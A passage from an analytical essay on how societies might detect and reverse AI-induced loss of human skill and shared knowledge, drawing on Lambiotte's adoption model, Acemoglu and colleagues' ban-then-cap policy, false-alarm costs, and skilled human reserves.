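Lambiotte tested something similar in his model of AI adoption, though the jump was too large for the overshoot formula to apply. The population started with most people working unaided and a benefit of b = 0.6, a value at which reliance on AI would also be stable. He raised b to 1.2, as a period of low prices might, and later returned it to 0.6.

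After 15 units of time at the higher benefit, the population went back to unaided work in every run. After 16 units, it stayed with AI in 30% of runs, and after 17 or more, it stayed in all of them. Where it stayed, it was still using AI when the simulations ended 400 units later. If people reconsider their use of AI once a week, 16 units is less than four months. If they reconsider once a month, and their skills change proportionally more slowly, it is 16 months.

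The time available depends on how fast skills erode. The table uses the weekly clock and keeps the speed of relearning fixed. The right-hand column shows how long the advantage must last for half of the runs to stay with AI.

| Time for an unused skill to fall to 37% | Advantage that locks in half of the runs |
|---|---|
| 20 weeks | 37 weeks |
| 10 weeks | 21 weeks |
| 5 weeks | 16 weeks |
| 2.5 weeks | 13 weeks |
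| 1.25 weeks | 11 weeks |

The results roughly follow a straight line, 9.1 weeks plus 1.4 times the erosion time. Lambiotte suggests that the fixed 9.1 weeks is the time a small minority of AI users needs to grow, and the rest is the time people need to lose their skills. If skills took a year to erode, the line would give about 19 months, but a year is far outside the range he tested.

The timing also depends on how many people are already experimenting with AI. When Lambiotte cut random switching from 2% to 0.5%, the critical time rose from 16 units to about 24 and became less predictable.

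No statistical warning could work on this timescale, because a test for rising autocorrelation needs about a hundred observations and a fortnightly survey would produce only eight in 16 weeks. The spread of AI would be easy to see, though. In a rough solution of Lambiotte's equations, adoption rises from about 3% to 20% in the first seven weeks, and to more than 50% by week 16. A regulator who noticed at week seven would have about nine weeks to find out what was happening, agree on a response and bring the benefit back down.

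The regulator would also have to know that this growth was dangerous, but adoption would look much the same early on if AI were simply a better tool that people could later stop using. In the simulations, the benefit falls back on schedule, but in reality AI has been getting cheaper and better. Someone would therefore have to lower the benefit deliberately, for instance with a tax, and keep it down against the wishes of the people who had just adopted AI.

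Tools that keep their users practising would slow erosion and so leave more time to act, although Lambiotte expects that they would not move the two thresholds. Lengthening the erosion time from 5 to 10 weeks would add only about 5 weeks, but developers could build such tools before anyone knew where the thresholds were.

### A ban followed by a cap

Acemoglu and colleagues worked out what a government could do after acting too late. In their model, accurate AI advice makes people put less effort into learning, and the knowledge that they share shrinks. The government can't improve the advice, but it can blur it by adding random noise. If the advice has precision τ and the noise has precision κ, users receive advice with precision

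1/(1/τ + 1/κ)

so noise as imprecise as the advice itself cuts the precision in half. With κ at zero, the noise drowns the advice completely.

The policy has two phases. The government first blocks all AI advice about individual cases, so that people have to learn for themselves and shared knowledge recovers. It then allows the advice again but permanently caps its accuracy at the level that is best in the long run.

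The earlier numerical example, with an elasticity of 5, shows why the policy needs both phases. Suppose advice with τ = 0.30 has reduced the stock of knowledge to 0.06. That is too low to recover under a cap of 0.15, but high enough to recover under a complete ban. If the government lifts the ban and sets no cap, the collapse starts again. The government has to keep the ban until the stock passes 0.10, the lowest level that can recover under the cap, and then impose the cap.

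The ban could last a very long time. Solving the model's equations for this example gives a ban of two generations if the stock has fallen to 0.09, six if it has fallen to 0.06, and more than 50 if it has fallen to 0.02. Acemoglu and colleagues don't specify the length of a generation. If it means a new cohort of trainees every five years, six generations is 30 years, a long time for a temporary measure. A government that acts while the stock is still high can impose the cap without a ban first.

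The proof that this policy is optimal leaves out the losses during the ban, because Acemoglu and colleagues judge policies by average welfare over an infinite future, and no finite transition changes that average. Patients whose doctors had to work without AI would probably judge the policy differently, and so would voters.

The planner also needs to know how much shared knowledge exists now, how much must exist before the ban can end, which level of accuracy is best, and at what level collapse becomes unavoidable. Nobody has measured any of these. The margin for error may also be small. As the community that pools its knowledge grows very large, the best accuracy in the model approaches 1/α of the collapse level, where α sets how steeply the burden of effort rises. With an elasticity of 5, α is 1.2 and the ratio is 83%. A planner who applied this ratio and overestimated the collapse level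 by more than 20% would set the cap above the true collapse level and cause a collapse.

Enforcement is another problem. A regulator could order a company to blur the advice from its medical software, but doctors could switch to a general chatbot or a model running on their own computers.

### What a false alarm costs

A government could gain time by acting on weaker evidence, but it would then act on more false alarms. The kind of test used on the lake makes this trade-off explicit. One standard version keeps a running score:

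E(today) = (1 + E(yesterday)) × L

where L is how many times likelier today's reading is if the system has changed than if it hasn't. The alarm goes off when E passes a chosen level A. In a system that hasn't changed, false alarms then come at least A days apart on average.

Suppose that once the system has changed, each day's reading is 1.5 times as likely under change as under no change. With A set to 100, the alarm comes on day nine. Raising A to 1,000 makes false alarms about ten times rarer but delays the alarm to day 15. A manager who can switch off the nutrients can probably wait the extra six days. In Lambiotte's model, if readings came weekly, six more readings would take more than a third of the 16 weeks.

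Whether a warning system with many false alarms is worth having also depends on how quickly the remedy works. In the earlier example of 1,000 lakes, only 16 of 114 alarms were correct. Suppose each response costs $1 million and each averted shift saves $10 million. Responding to every alarm costs $114 million and saves $160 million if every response to a correct alarm succeeds. If half of those responses come too late, the saving drops to $80 million, and managers would do better to ignore the alarms.

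This favours a first response that takes few resources and is easy to undo. After an alarm about skills, for example, a hospital could have some of its doctors work without AI for two weeks and test them before anyone considered a ban. The first response also takes time, so it makes sense only if it is quick.

### People who never stopped practising

Instead of waiting for a warning, a society could act early to preserve its ability to reverse a change. For example, a profession might decide to do a tenth of its work without AI, either by having every member work unaided one day in ten or by having a tenth of its members never use AI.

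In Lambiotte's model, if people learn and forget at the same speed, someone who practises a tenth of the time keeps only about a tenth of full skill. At b = 0.6, nobody would give up AI to copy them. Permanent non-users keep their full skill, so their work is worth 1, and others can see that it is. An approximate solution of the model's equations suggests that at b = 0.6, a tenth of the population never switching to AI would be enough to draw everyone else back to unaided work, even if the others had lost all their skill.

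Such a reserve would cost fairly little. While AI-assisted work is worth 1.2 and expert work is worth 1, making up the difference for a tenth of the population costs less than 2% of total output. The reserve also works without a forecast or knowledge of where the threshold is. It doesn't prevent people from adopting AI while AI pays better, but it keeps a return to expert work possible when conditions change.

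Shared knowledge needs a larger reserve because it depends on how many people contribute. In the example with τ = 0.30, about a fifth of the population would have to work without AI advice to prevent the collapse, provided they started before much knowledge was lost. The stock of knowledge would then settle at around 0.3 instead of 0.8, which is still a heavy loss.

The hardest practical question is who would accept help from the reserve. If doctors with AI make fewer mistakes, a hospital can't easily send every tenth patient to a doctor without it. It could instead have the reserve doctors examine each patient first and let the AI check their conclusions. The patient would still benefit from the AI, and the doctors would still practise, though perhaps less carefully if they knew a check was coming. Pilots practise emergencies in simulators for a similar reason, but a simulator only preserves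 skills for situations its designers thought of.

A reserve of skilled people also wouldn't help much if the loss were political. Kulveit and colleagues worry that the state will no longer need people's work, and a government in that position could ignore skilled citizens as easily as unskilled ones. The equivalent safeguard would keep some decisions dependent on people's consent, for instance by requiring human officers to carry out arrests. A government would have to adopt such a rule while citizens could still enforce it.
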